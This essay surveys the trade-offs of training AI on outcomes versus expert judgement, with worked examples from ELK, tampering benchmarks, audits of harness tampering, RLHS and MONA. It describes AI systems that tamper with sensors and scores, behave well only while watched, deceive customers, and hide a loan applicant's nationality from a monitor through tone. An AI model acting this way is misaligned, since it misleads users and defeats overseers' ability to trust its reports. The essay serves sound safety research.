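The experiments on sales and approval apply most directly where the system's own words produce the measured result, as in sales pitches, product recommendations, fundraising and chatbots rewarded for return visits. In a sales pitch, a false claim may work as well as a true one in getting a customer to buy.

A model that privately forecasts an election can't gain votes for a candidate by writing a more persuasive forecast, and if it trains on past elections, it can't influence the results at all. The findings on deceptive campaign statements therefore don't apply to it. But it can still score well by finding a leaked answer or exploiting a flawed scoring rule, so the findings on exploited tests do apply.

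Publishing a forecast can change this. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, but a widely trusted forecast of 95% would cause enough withdrawals to raise the chance to 95%. A forecast of 10%, if it left the chance unchanged, would have an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The forecast of 95% would have a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Both forecasts would be accurate, but a system rewarded for its Brier score would do better by publishing the one that makes the bank likely to fail.

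An AI investment adviser can gain influence over the results used to train it. While it trains on old share prices, nothing it writes can affect them. Once it has many clients, its recommendation of a small company could by itself push up the share price. If the developers kept training it on one-week returns, they would reward it for tips that attract buyers, even if the price fell back a month later.

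## Do outcomes solve the problem of judging strong systems, or postpone it?

An adviser whose tips push up a share price changes the outcome, but the exchange still records the price correctly. A more capable system might be able to change the record as well. In the last footnote of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra gives this as her reason for finding it scary to rely entirely on outcomes. Her argument has five steps:

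1. People usually find it easier to recognise a good outcome than to work out what to do, especially once some time has passed.
2. Outcomes are therefore a tempting way to train a system that knows more than its supervisors.
3. A much stronger system could compromise the cameras and sensors that measure outcomes, and people could then no longer tell whether an outcome was acceptable.
4. From then on, developers would need some other way to judge the system.
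5. Developers who had relied on outcomes until then would have had little practice at this.

Cotra therefore describes early reliance on outcomes as "kicking the can down the road". Her argument depends on the value of practice, and she doesn't claim that outcomes are a bad signal today. She expects good supervision to involve many practical details, such as how to choose and train the judges, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. If researchers work on these early, they will also first encounter the serious problems in models that are too weak to do catastrophic harm.

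Ought made a similar argument a year later. It expects that strong systems will eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that is the easiest way to get a high score. It also expects that trouble with early advanced systems will convince people that they should judge the process instead of the outcome, but developers could switch only if somebody had already worked out how.

Cotra mentions only corrupted sensors in the footnote, but people often combine that worry with three others. For example, a system might run a business and be rewarded based on the profit.

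| Problem | Example | Would tamper-proof measurements solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system corrupts the measurement | It falsifies the accounts | Yes |
| Harm comes before the result | It takes a gamble that bankrupts the firm before the annual accounts are ready | No |
| Nobody measures what matters | It raises profit by misleading customers | No |
| The system behaves well only while people are checking | It runs the firm honestly until it controls the bank accounts | No, because the honest years produce good measurements |

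### Corrupted measurements: the guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that uses these predictions to choose actions. In the best-known example, also used in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. One plan might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief take it and tamper with the cameras so that it still appears to be there.

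If the program chooses plans by their predicted camera images, nothing makes it favour guarding the diamond over tampering. If guarding the diamond has a 95% chance of producing the right images and tampering has a 99% chance, the program will choose tampering, even though nobody built it to deceive.

The model may be able to predict the tampering, so people could ask it whether the diamond is really safe. The difficulty is training it to answer honestly. Two different rules for answering can look the same in training:

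| What happens | Images | Honest answer | Answer based on the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty vault | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the images | Diamond | Stolen | Safe |

If the training examples include only the first two cases, both rules earn full reward. People can't add the third case, because they wouldn't know the correct answer when the deception worked. The Alignment Research Center reported in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that, for every training method it had considered, it could describe a case where the model would answer wrongly despite having the information to answer correctly. It also acknowledged that such cases might never arise in practice.

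Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into mathematics. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own beliefs. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that its evaluator would believe. They prove three results, stated here in simplified form:

- If a system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are also the true ones. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty wherever the evaluator can recognise the truth.
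- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every system that earns the highest possible reward in all conditions is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The third result applies to training methods that treat all equally successful systems alike. It shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. The theorem would not cover a method that favoured honest systems on some other basis, perhaps by examining their internal workings. Ordinary training might also happen to favour honesty, for example if it is simpler for a network to report what it has worked out than to model what someone else would believe, but only experiments can settle whether it does.

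### Can anyone detect the tampering?

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built the vault in computer code as a list that starts with a diamond in it. Short pieces of code act as a robber and a protector. Three measurements then record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, while other code sets the shine reading and the description to the values a diamond would give.

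The experiment tested whether a model's internal activity could reveal such cases:

1. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements from the code.
2. They used 5,000 simple cases that they knew were free of tampering, and 20,000 harder ones. In 10% of the harder cases, all three measurements indicated a diamond that wasn't there.
3. They trained detectors on the model's internal activity without telling them which of the harder cases were fakes. One detector learned to recognise cases where the measurements contradicted each other, which suggests that someone tried to tamper and partly failed.
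4. They tested how often each detector rated a real diamond above a fake one.

Four methods beat the simple baselines, though by how much is unclear. According to the paper's main text, they fall well short of a detector trained on the true answers, but in its summary table they come close to it.

The results were weaker on more realistic tasks. Roger and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories about an AI system that must reach a profit target, and in some, the system plans to forge the bank's website and transaction records. The best detector was far from perfect, and some methods tended to rate the fake profits as more genuine than the real ones. No method did much better than the simple baselines at telling correct programs from incorrect ones that passed all their tests.

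The researchers designed the tampering, so the experiment is evidence about detecting tampering, not about whether training makes a system tamper. By 2026, people could look for tampering in systems that rewrite their own software. A self-improving agent of this kind has a language model and a harness, the program that runs the model, gives it tools, scores its attempts and stores the results. The agent proposes a change to the harness, tries it on a set of tasks and keeps the versions that do well. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example of tampering in which two edited lines replace the recorded accuracy with a perfect score.

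To find out which AI models could detect such edits, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol add tampering to real harness changes, with a harmless edit at the same place for comparison. The best auditor found 86.7% of the tampering. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model they then used to audit real runs, found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

| Self-improving system | Share of changes in which the auditor found tampering |
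|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| DGM | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| AFlow | 18.3% |

False alarms could explain the lowest rate. If the auditor wrongly flags 6.3% of harmless edits and its errors are independent, a change with three harmless edits has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Explaining the highest rate this way would require about 29 harmless edits per change.

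Wang and colleagues also define tampering broadly, to include incomplete records and results credited to the wrong version, whether or not the change raised the agent's score. Much of it may be careless programming, so the table doesn't show how often these agents faked success. But the tampering often persisted in the line of versions that led to the best agent, so choosing versions by their measured results evidently hadn't removed it.

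### Harm that comes before the result

Accurate sensors can't prevent damage that is done before they report it. Suppose an AI adviser recommends investments to 10,000 pensioners every week, and its developers train it on one-year returns. If it has learned to take a hidden risk, it will give about 52 rounds of bad advice before the first result arrives. Training on that result may prevent the same mistake in future, but it won't recover the money the pensioners have already lost.

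The essay *What failure looks like* describes more serious versions, such as an automated company that takes its investors' money and runs. In the worst case, many automated systems fail together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, and people can't recover. Even an accurate record of the failure would then be useless as a training signal.

Developers can reduce this danger by first trying a system on small, reversible tasks, where they can catch mistakes that show up at a small scale. They would still miss a strategy that is harmless with $10,000 and disastrous with $10 billion, or a system that behaves differently when more is at stake. An expert who examines the plan beforehand could stop either, but only if the expert understands the plan well enough to see the danger.

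### What nobody measures

The first part of *What failure looks like* needs neither corrupted sensors nor a sudden disaster. An AI system that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. It can't use the same trial and error to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether that would lead to the kind of society he wants. The essay gives several pairs of goals like this:

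| Easy to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Fewer reported crimes | Fewer crimes |
| Higher reported life satisfaction | A better life |
| More wealth on paper | More real control over resources |

Goals that are easy to measure are already easier to pursue than goals that are not. *What failure looks like* predicts that machine learning will widen this gap, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. In this scenario, people at first notice when a measure doesn't reflect what they want, and they choose a better one. Later, the system becomes too complicated for them to correct by reasoning alone, and the corrections themselves require trial and error. For example, investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to do some good with the money, while their advisers convince them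 that they are succeeding when they are not.

The earlier experiments in which chatbots gained approval and became less helpful support the first part of this prediction on a small scale, but they provide little evidence about a whole economy. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, though it doesn't claim that its objections are decisive. In its summary, the argument depends on machine learning favouring measurable goals much more strongly than people and their institutions already do. Companies have pursued profit for centuries, and societies have limited the damage with laws, competition and public criticism. It is unclear whether these limits will keep working when AI systems are better than people at finding ways around them.

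Expert judgement has an advantage here because an expert can ask whether customers understood what they were buying, even if no database records it. But once developers train on the expert's answers, those answers become another measurement the system can game.

### Good behaviour only while people are checking

The second part of *What failure looks like* considers systems that try to gain influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour earns a high reward. A system trying to gain influence has good reason to perform well during training, because people give more responsibility to systems that do. Its record would look the same as that of a system that was only trying to do the job.

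*What failure looks like* says it is unclear how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals could make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending.

Punishing the tampering that people discover can make the remaining tampering harder to find. In a simplified example, training tries 1,000 versions of a system, 100 of which tamper with the measurements, and investigators catch 90 of those. Removing the 90 reduces the share of tamperers from 10% to 1.1%, but the ten that remain all use methods that the investigators miss. If their fake results multiply the odds of choosing a tamperer by 1.5 in each round of training, tamperers will make up 39% of all versions after ten rounds, and the investigators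 will have recorded no new incidents.

The numbers are invented, and real tampering may be clumsy enough that investigators keep catching it. But the example shows how, as METR worries, a drop in visible misbehaviour in later models could mean only that the misbehaviour is better hidden.

### How much is a delay worth?

Even if outcomes only postpone the problem, researchers could use the extra time to develop better supervision, with help from stronger AI systems. The value of the delay depends on how much of this work they do.

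Suppose expert judgement will stop being good enough in four years and outcomes in ten. If researchers work on supervision at the same pace either way, relying on outcomes gives them six more years. But if results look so good that developers cut this work to 30% of its former level, ten years will produce only as much progress as three years at full effort, less than the four they would have had with expert judgement. In this example, the delay helps only if more than 40% of the effort continues.

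Success with outcome training could easily reduce the effort put into judging strong systems. *What failure looks like* warns that people who are good at correcting small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger. Cotra adds that learning to train models on fuzzy tasks would provide better advice and research help when AI becomes much more powerful. If developers concentrate on tasks with measurable results, AI will help people who pursue clicks or money more than people who pursue goals such as scientific understanding.

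Early practice may not help either, because a supervision method that works on today's models may fail on much stronger ones. In that case, the extra time would have been worth more than the practice. Cotra's argument is most convincing if the lessons apply to stronger models and developers would otherwise neglect the work. It isn't a reason to avoid outcomes altogether, and she proposed using them to check models trained on expert judgement.

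### Sensors may last longer than expert understanding

Step three of Cotra's argument leaves open when the sensors will fail. People don't need to understand an engineer's calculations to see that a bridge is still standing. For the same reason, a simple measurement might remain reliable long after experts have stopped understanding a system's plans.

Several independent measurements are better still. If a system has a 70% chance of fooling any one sensor, it has a 17% chance of fooling all of five independent ones and less than a 0.1% chance of fooling all of twenty. But if all twenty sensors send their readings through the same computer, the system only has to compromise that computer.

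Some sensors can also serve as held-out measures. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* points out that a planner gains nothing by faking a reading that doesn't affect its score, so it won't fake it if doing so takes any effort it could use elsewhere. This works less well against a thief, who wants to fool the owner and so has a reason to fool every sensor. Like any held-out measure, the sensors also lose their independence if developers use them to select systems.

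Independent sensors solve only the first problem, corrupted measurements. Twenty accurate cameras can confirm that the diamond is in the vault, but not whether the owner would have been better off selling it.

### Experts can be fooled too

Developers who give up outcomes have to use something else, so the case against outcomes needs to include a comparison with the alternatives. Wen and colleagues showed that training on approval can teach a model to mislead its evaluators. Friedl and colleagues' theorems also apply to any evaluator with limited knowledge, whether a person or a measuring system. A system trained on experts' ratings may learn to say what the experts would believe.

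If a reviewer scored every proposed action before anyone carried it out, and developers never used the results in training, then training wouldn't reward a system for later taking control of a camera. Training would still reward proposals that sound better than they are. Such proposals are usually less dangerous than a system taking control of equipment, but a persuasive one could still lead people to approve a harmful plan.

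This protection makes the system less useful. Suppose an AI system designing a battery proposes repeating one measurement at a slightly lower temperature. This could be the key experiment or a waste of a week, and the reviewer might have to redo much of the analysis behind the proposal to tell which. A reviewer who approves only what they understand would also have rejected some of AlphaGo Zero's best moves. This kind of supervision reduces a system's usefulness more as the system knows more that its reviewers don't.

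Approving each step doesn't reveal the system's aims either. The reviewer sees the proposal but may not see the computation that produced it. Since reviewers tend to approve actions with good consequences, training could produce a system that pursues approval, the consequences, or something else that usually accompanies them. Friedl and colleagues prove that when two goals lead to the same best behaviour in training, the system may learn either one, and may competently pursue the wrong one in new conditions.

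Ought's response is to build systems from small parts that people understand and to limit how much hidden computation each part can do. This leaves less room for hidden plans, but probably also less room for discoveries that people can't follow. Ought thinks we would probably be in good shape if, around the time AI transforms society, most systems relied mainly on understandable processes, even if they also had small amounts of training on outcomes.

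### Which parts of the argument can be tested?

Most of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could investigate before any system is better than every expert. To do so, they would need tasks whose true results they know but can hide from both the system and its supervisors.

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| People judge outcomes better than proposals | Have experts rate the same decisions before and after the results, then compare both sets of ratings with fuller evidence that arrives later |
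| Stronger systems will defeat the sensors | Train models of increasing ability on sensor readings in a simulated workplace, and vary how many sensors there are and how independent they are |
| Some systems behave well only when people are checking | After training, give the models convincing signs that nobody will measure the result, and record what they do |
| Practice on weaker models carries over | Develop a supervision method on weaker models, then use it unchanged on stronger ones |
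| Outcomes fail before expert judgement does | Train matching models on each signal, and see which one's true performance falls first as ability increases |

The last test would be the most useful for choosing between the signals, because it measures both weaknesses on the same task. The supervisors would need to know less than the model, as in Cotra's sandwiching experiments, and the model would need to have a realistic way to compromise the sensors. If the sensors were nearly perfect and the supervisors were hurried, or the reverse, the experiment's design would determine the result.

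Finding tampering in such a test would be stronger evidence than finding none, since a real system may have options that the simulation leaves out. Whether developers would use a delay well is also a factual question, but about companies and governments rather than models. Outsiders could get some idea of the answer by tracking how much staff time and computing power developers spend on supervision as their systems' measured results improve.

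## How can results and expert judgement be used together?

Developers who don't want to reward a system for its results can still use those results to measure how much it has learned from experts. Developers can also show experts the results before asking for a rating, or reward the system for results on only part of the task.

### Results as a yardstick

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposes training two stock-picking models. One learns from hedge-fund analysts who have AI assistance, and the other learns from data on which shares went up over a year. The second model is used only to show how much the first could have learned.

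Cotra gives no formula, but a natural measure is the share of the possible improvement that expert training achieves:

share recovered = (expert-trained − baseline) / (hindsight-trained − baseline)

Each term is the score of a copy of the same model on new picks, and the baseline copy has had neither kind of training. Suppose the baseline's picks beat the market 50% of the time, the expert-trained model's 52% and the hindsight-trained model's 54%. Expert training recovers 2 of the 4 percentage points gained from hindsight training, so the share recovered is 50%. If the analysts then get better tools and the share rises to 90%, the tools probably helped. Ye and Benton used a similar share for stories and experiment plans, but based their ceiling on a language model's opinion instead of stock prices.

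The share is a ratio of two small differences, so it is very sensitive to noise. If each of the three models makes 1,000 independent picks, the standard error of the share is about 48 percentage points, so a measured share of 50% could easily occur even if the analysts taught the model nothing. With 10,000 picks each, the standard error is about 15 points.

The hindsight-trained model may also set the ceiling too low. If it had too few results to learn from and reached only 51%, the share would be 200%, which would mean that the model trained on the analysts' judgements had learned something that the hindsight-trained model hadn't learned from the returns. A share of 100% could mean that both models fall equally short of what the base model could do.

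A low share doesn't show what went wrong. Cotra suggests building tools to inspect a model's internal workings and trying them first on AlphaGo Zero, to see whether professional Go players can learn new ideas from it. Analysts could later use the same tools to check whether a stock-picking model is choosing the best stocks it can.

The yardstick would be most useful for tasks that have no usable results. Developers could find the supervision method that recovers the most on share prices, weather and elections, then use it to train a model that gives policy advice. They would be assuming that the method carries over to policy advice, which is easier to believe if it has worked in several unrelated fields.

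### Ratings given after the consequences

Someone who rates a shop's chatbot at the end of a conversation is partly rating their own prediction of how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can raise that rating by making a product sound better than it is. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by showing raters what followed before asking for their opinion. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, because a language model simulates the consequences:

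1. The chatbot sees the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer can't see the features but needs a particular one, such as a television with 8K resolution.
2. The customer questions the chatbot, then buys one product or nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, for example whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. The customer compares two such experiences and chooses the better one.
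5. The chatbot learns from these choices.

The comparison version skipped step 3, so the customer chose straight after the conversation. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer in both versions and simulated the consequences in the main experiment. The chatbots were much smaller models.

Liang and colleagues also calculated how much each customer really benefited. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,750 when $1,400 would have been enough scored 0.8. The table gives results for a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B.

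| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | Real benefit, from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own base model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, yet nearly all of them were delighted. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

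Two hundred people then tested two of the chatbots in a simulated shop, half of them using each one. These people did not train the chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

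The two groups were about equally satisfied until they learned what they had bought, which is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters.

It is weaker evidence about simulated consequences. Liang and colleagues argue that a mistaken simulation gives the chatbot no reason to deceive, as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation. But the mistakes can still teach the chatbot to give bad advice. In the shop, the simulator had to do little more than compare a product with a requirement. For a stock adviser, it would have to predict share prices, and if it overrated share buybacks as the analysts do, the ratings would pass on that error.

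The rater also has to see far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as the rater sees more of it, but more slowly when later benefits count for more. If each month counts 10% less than the one before, a year of hindsight covers 72% of the total value. If each month counts only 1% less, as it might for retirement savings, a year covers 11%.

Some consequences stay hidden however long the rater waits. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing received no new information, so those whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a purchase never found out. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned to wrongly talk customers out of purchases, and delayed ratings wouldn't discourage it.

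### Approval without results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach and keeps real results out of the overseer's judgement. This is meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps, where an early step looks harmless but makes a later reward easier to get.

Suppose an investment adviser chooses a benchmark and then picks shares. The adviser earns a reward if the shares beat the benchmark, and a reviewer scores the choice of benchmark.

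| Choice of benchmark | Reviewer's score | Later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Easy to beat | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy benchmark because its total is higher, even though the reviewer scored it lower. Scoring every step therefore isn't enough to prevent this kind of cheating.

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. For each step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours whatever has the highest expected value of

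rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

where r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. MONA instead uses

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much this step will help later on. The overseer thinks ahead, but the training program ignores later rewards. In the example, the adviser would learn to choose the fair benchmark.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three tasks. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and the third was a simple grid world.

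| Task | Possible cheat | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write ten tests for a program, then a program that passes them | Write correct but very easy tests | Higher measured reward, worse programs | Lower measured reward, better programs |
| Remove the nationality from a loan application, then decide using only the new text | Hide the nationality in the wording | Scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality | Scored about as high as is possible without it |
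| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with one box, then push in both | Learned to block the camera | Didn't learn to block the camera |

On the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected training on the first.

In the loan data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, whereas cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model trained in the ordinary way conveyed it through the tone of the summary instead. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application called her Welsh, the summary praised her very low debt-to-income ratio, but when it called her English, the summary warned that she had very little money left over. Swapping the nationalities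 sharply reduced this model's accuracy but did not affect the MONA model's.

These are small demonstrations. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers told the model to behave like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

The cheating returned when approval was based on results. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish the loan decision and used its result to score the rewritten application. The model in training learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the application's tone, where the frozen model could use it. They cite this as a danger of hindsight feedback like that in *RLHS*.

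The two papers deal with different failures, so neither refutes the other. A flattering or false answer takes only one step, so MONA doesn't prevent it. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that just lists the answers the tests expect. The shop experiment was not designed to test cheating that builds up over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining foresight approval with better tools to help overseers recognise a bad step, and making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

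### Can a system surpass the person who approves its steps?

MONA can reduce performance. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with MONA would have difficulty learning such a move, because no human overseer could have predicted how useful it was.

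They nevertheless argue that MONA can produce systems that are better than people, and they prove a limited version of this. Suppose the approval score is the chance of winning if a human expert takes over after the step:

- The expert's usual move leads to a win 50% of the time.
- Another move leads to a win 60% of the time, because it leaves the expert in a better position.
- A third move leads to a win 90% of the time with brilliant play afterwards, but only 40% of the time if the expert continues.

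A system trained with MONA would learn the second move, so it would beat the expert. It wouldn't learn the third, because the expert couldn't use it. The proof shows that the system does at least as well as the expert, provided that the approval scores are exact. If the scores assumed perfect play afterwards, the system would learn the best possible strategy, but an overseer who could calculate those scores would already know that strategy.

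A stronger overseer could raise this limit. Since MONA needs the overseer only during training, a team of experts with AI assistants could spend weeks on one judgement. The finished system might then outperform any single expert, though not the whole team. The difficulty would be building such a team, which depends on how far AI assistance can improve people's judgement.

An overseer who wants good performance also has to think about consequences. Extra money, data or influence helps with almost any plan, so the overseer may approve steps that gain them, and the system may learn to seek them. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo's objection that a model may learn to plan ahead even when it is trained only on immediate rewards. They accept that MONA removes an incentive to cheat but does not guarantee good behaviour.

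The MONA paper did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, arguing that developers could still notice and correct most cheating. It predicts that the method will matter when they no longer can. MONA could matter sooner for developers who can't tolerate even a few disguised failures, since training against a weak monitor can teach a system to avoid detection.

### Predictions in place of late results

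An approval score is a person's prediction of what a step will lead to. Developers can also make such predictions from data. When the result they care about is years away, economists often measure something earlier, called a surrogate, and use it to estimate the later result.

Suppose past records show that people who have a job a year after a training course earn $100,000 more over the next decade than people who don't. If a new course raises the share with a job after one year by 10 percentage points, the predicted gain is 10% of $100,000, or $10,000 per participant. This prediction can be made after one year, without waiting another ten to measure earnings.

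This works only if the course affects later earnings entirely through those first jobs, and if the jobs are as good as the ones in the records. A course that rushed people into temporary work could raise the surrogate just as much but add almost nothing to their later earnings. Someone therefore has to judge why the surrogate predicted earnings in the past and whether it still will. An AI system rewarded for raising the surrogate could also learn to do so without raising earnings.

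In AI research, results may come within days but cost too much to collect for every idea. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose better ways of training small language models. A proposal's real gain is how much it reduces the small model's prediction error compared with a standard recipe. They estimate that measuring the gain for 25,600 proposals could take about 1.15 million hours of processor time and cost more than $16 million.

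They used predicted gains instead:

1. They ran 100 real experiments and put the results in the prompt of GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model.
2. Qwen wrote proposals in groups of eight, and GPT-6 Sol predicted the gain from each one.
3. A program turned the predictions into rewards. It capped extreme predictions, gave a bonus for less common ideas and penalised proposals that repeated old ones or couldn't be carried out.
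4. Three times during training, the researchers ran the proposals with the highest predictions and added the real results to GPT-6 Sol's prompt.

This took 200 real experiments, which together with the predictions cost about $40,000. The researchers then ran real experiments to test new proposals on tasks they had kept out of training. The table covers models that write one token at a time and shows gains in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

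| Source of the proposals | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| Qwen before training, with 300 experiments in its prompt | 4.0 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with 300 experiments in its prompt | 6.2 | 29.6% |
| Qwen after training | 17.1 | 39.2% |

The trained model made better proposals than GPT-6 Sol, the judge whose predictions it had learned from. It clearly surpassed its judge, but the judge also had real results to correct it. Lin and colleagues did not compare the model with human researchers, so the experiment doesn't show that it surpassed human experts.

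The corrections were essential. When the researchers never updated the original 100 results, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at telling which of two proposals was better fell from 72% early in training to 37% by the end of an extended run, worse than a coin toss. With new results, it was 61%. Without them, the system being trained had learned to produce more of the kinds of proposal that GPT-6 Sol overrated.

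For example, GPT-6 Sol predicted that one change to the training algorithm would improve a model called NanoChat, but the change made it worse. Without new results, the change's share of Qwen's proposals for NanoChat grew from 30% to 79%. When the researchers tested the change and added the result, its share fell to 8%.

The choice of proposals to check also mattered. Checking the highest-rated proposals led to an average gain of 17.1, while checking randomly chosen ones with the same number of real experiments led to 10.8. Developers who can get only a few real results should therefore use them to check the work their judge rates highest.

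This design uses human or model judgement in two places. GPT-6 Sol's prediction is a foresight judgement, even though it is a number. People also decided that lowering prediction error in a small model was worth pursuing, so if the aim is a large and useful model, the real experiments are a surrogate too. Lin and colleagues caution that measured gains don't guarantee safety or broader usefulness.

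An investment adviser could use the same method, but correcting the predictor with three rounds of new one-year returns would take three years. During each year, the adviser could learn to exploit the predictor's latest mistakes.

### Experts set the limits and results choose

Experts can also narrow the options, with results used to choose among the rest. In Ought's mixed version of the business adviser, people make a shortlist and a predictor of long-term results picks from it.

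Ought describes a similar mixture for a search engine. People break the question of whether a page is trustworthy into smaller ones, such as whether its author is an expert, and separate models learn to answer them. Users' ratings then adjust only how much weight each answer gets. Researchers did something similar when they combined doctors' observations of tissue samples into a formula that predicted survival.

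Experts could also leave the predictor more options by removing only those they consider unacceptable. Suppose the options' returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the predictor's ranking has a correlation of 0.1 with those returns. Compared with picking at random, picking the top-ranked option adds 2.3 percentage points to the expected return when there are five options and 5.0 when there are 100.

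But a longer list also makes it more likely that the experts will miss a bad option and the predictor will choose it. Suppose five of the 100 options are strategies that sell insurance against a market crash. The predictor learned from a period without a crash, so it ranks these five at the top. If the experts recognise each one 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will miss at least one 41% of the time, and the predictor will then choose one they missed. Even if they recognise each strategy 99% of the time, this will happen in about 5% of cases.

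The experts may also remove the best option because they don't understand it. Developers can check for this mistake when the options are shares, but not when they are medical treatments that nobody received.

If developers adjust more and more of a system to raise one overall measure, its parts may stop doing the jobs people gave them. Ought proposes including a separate evaluator in the system to reject any change that would blur these roles, even if the change improves results. Ought admits that this protection is fragile because it works only for individual systems and assumes a clear line between parts with an understandable role and parts without one.

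### Scoring the evaluators

Developers can also use outcomes to reward the evaluators instead of the system. Analysts would forecast how each of the system's recommendations will turn out, and the system would learn from these forecasts straight away. A year later, the developers would score the forecasts against the actual returns and give the more accurate analysts more weight.

This makes good use of slow results, because an evaluator who has improved through a few hundred results can then judge any number of new recommendations. But it still takes many results to find out which evaluators are good. If one analyst is right about 55% of shares and another about 50%, each has to make about 800 independent forecasts before the expected difference is twice its standard error. At 100 forecasts a year, that takes eight years. A model acting as evaluator could make the forecasts much faster by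 using past data, but it would have the same leakage problems as any other forecasting model.

Evaluators who earn money for predicting a measurement may also approve of cheating on it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a prediction market for the loan task. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would see only the high price and approve the summary, rewarding the cheating that MONA was meant to prevent. Developers could ask the traders to explain their forecasts, but somebody would still have to judge whether the client would object to the method.

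| Design | What it needs | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Results as a yardstick | A related task with thousands of reliable results | The supervision method may not work on tasks without results |
| Ratings after the consequences | Consequences that arrive soon, or a good simulator | Raters miss later harm and inherit the simulator's mistakes |
| Approval without results | Steps small enough for the overseer to judge | Persuasive but bad single steps, and good steps that the overseer rejects |
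| Predicted results | Real results to correct the predictor throughout training | The system exploits errors faster than new results can correct them |
| Experts exclude options, results rank the rest | Experts who recognise nearly every dangerous option | The predictor picks a dangerous option that the experts missed |
| Evaluators scored on results | Hundreds of results for each evaluator | Evaluators approve of work that games the measurement |
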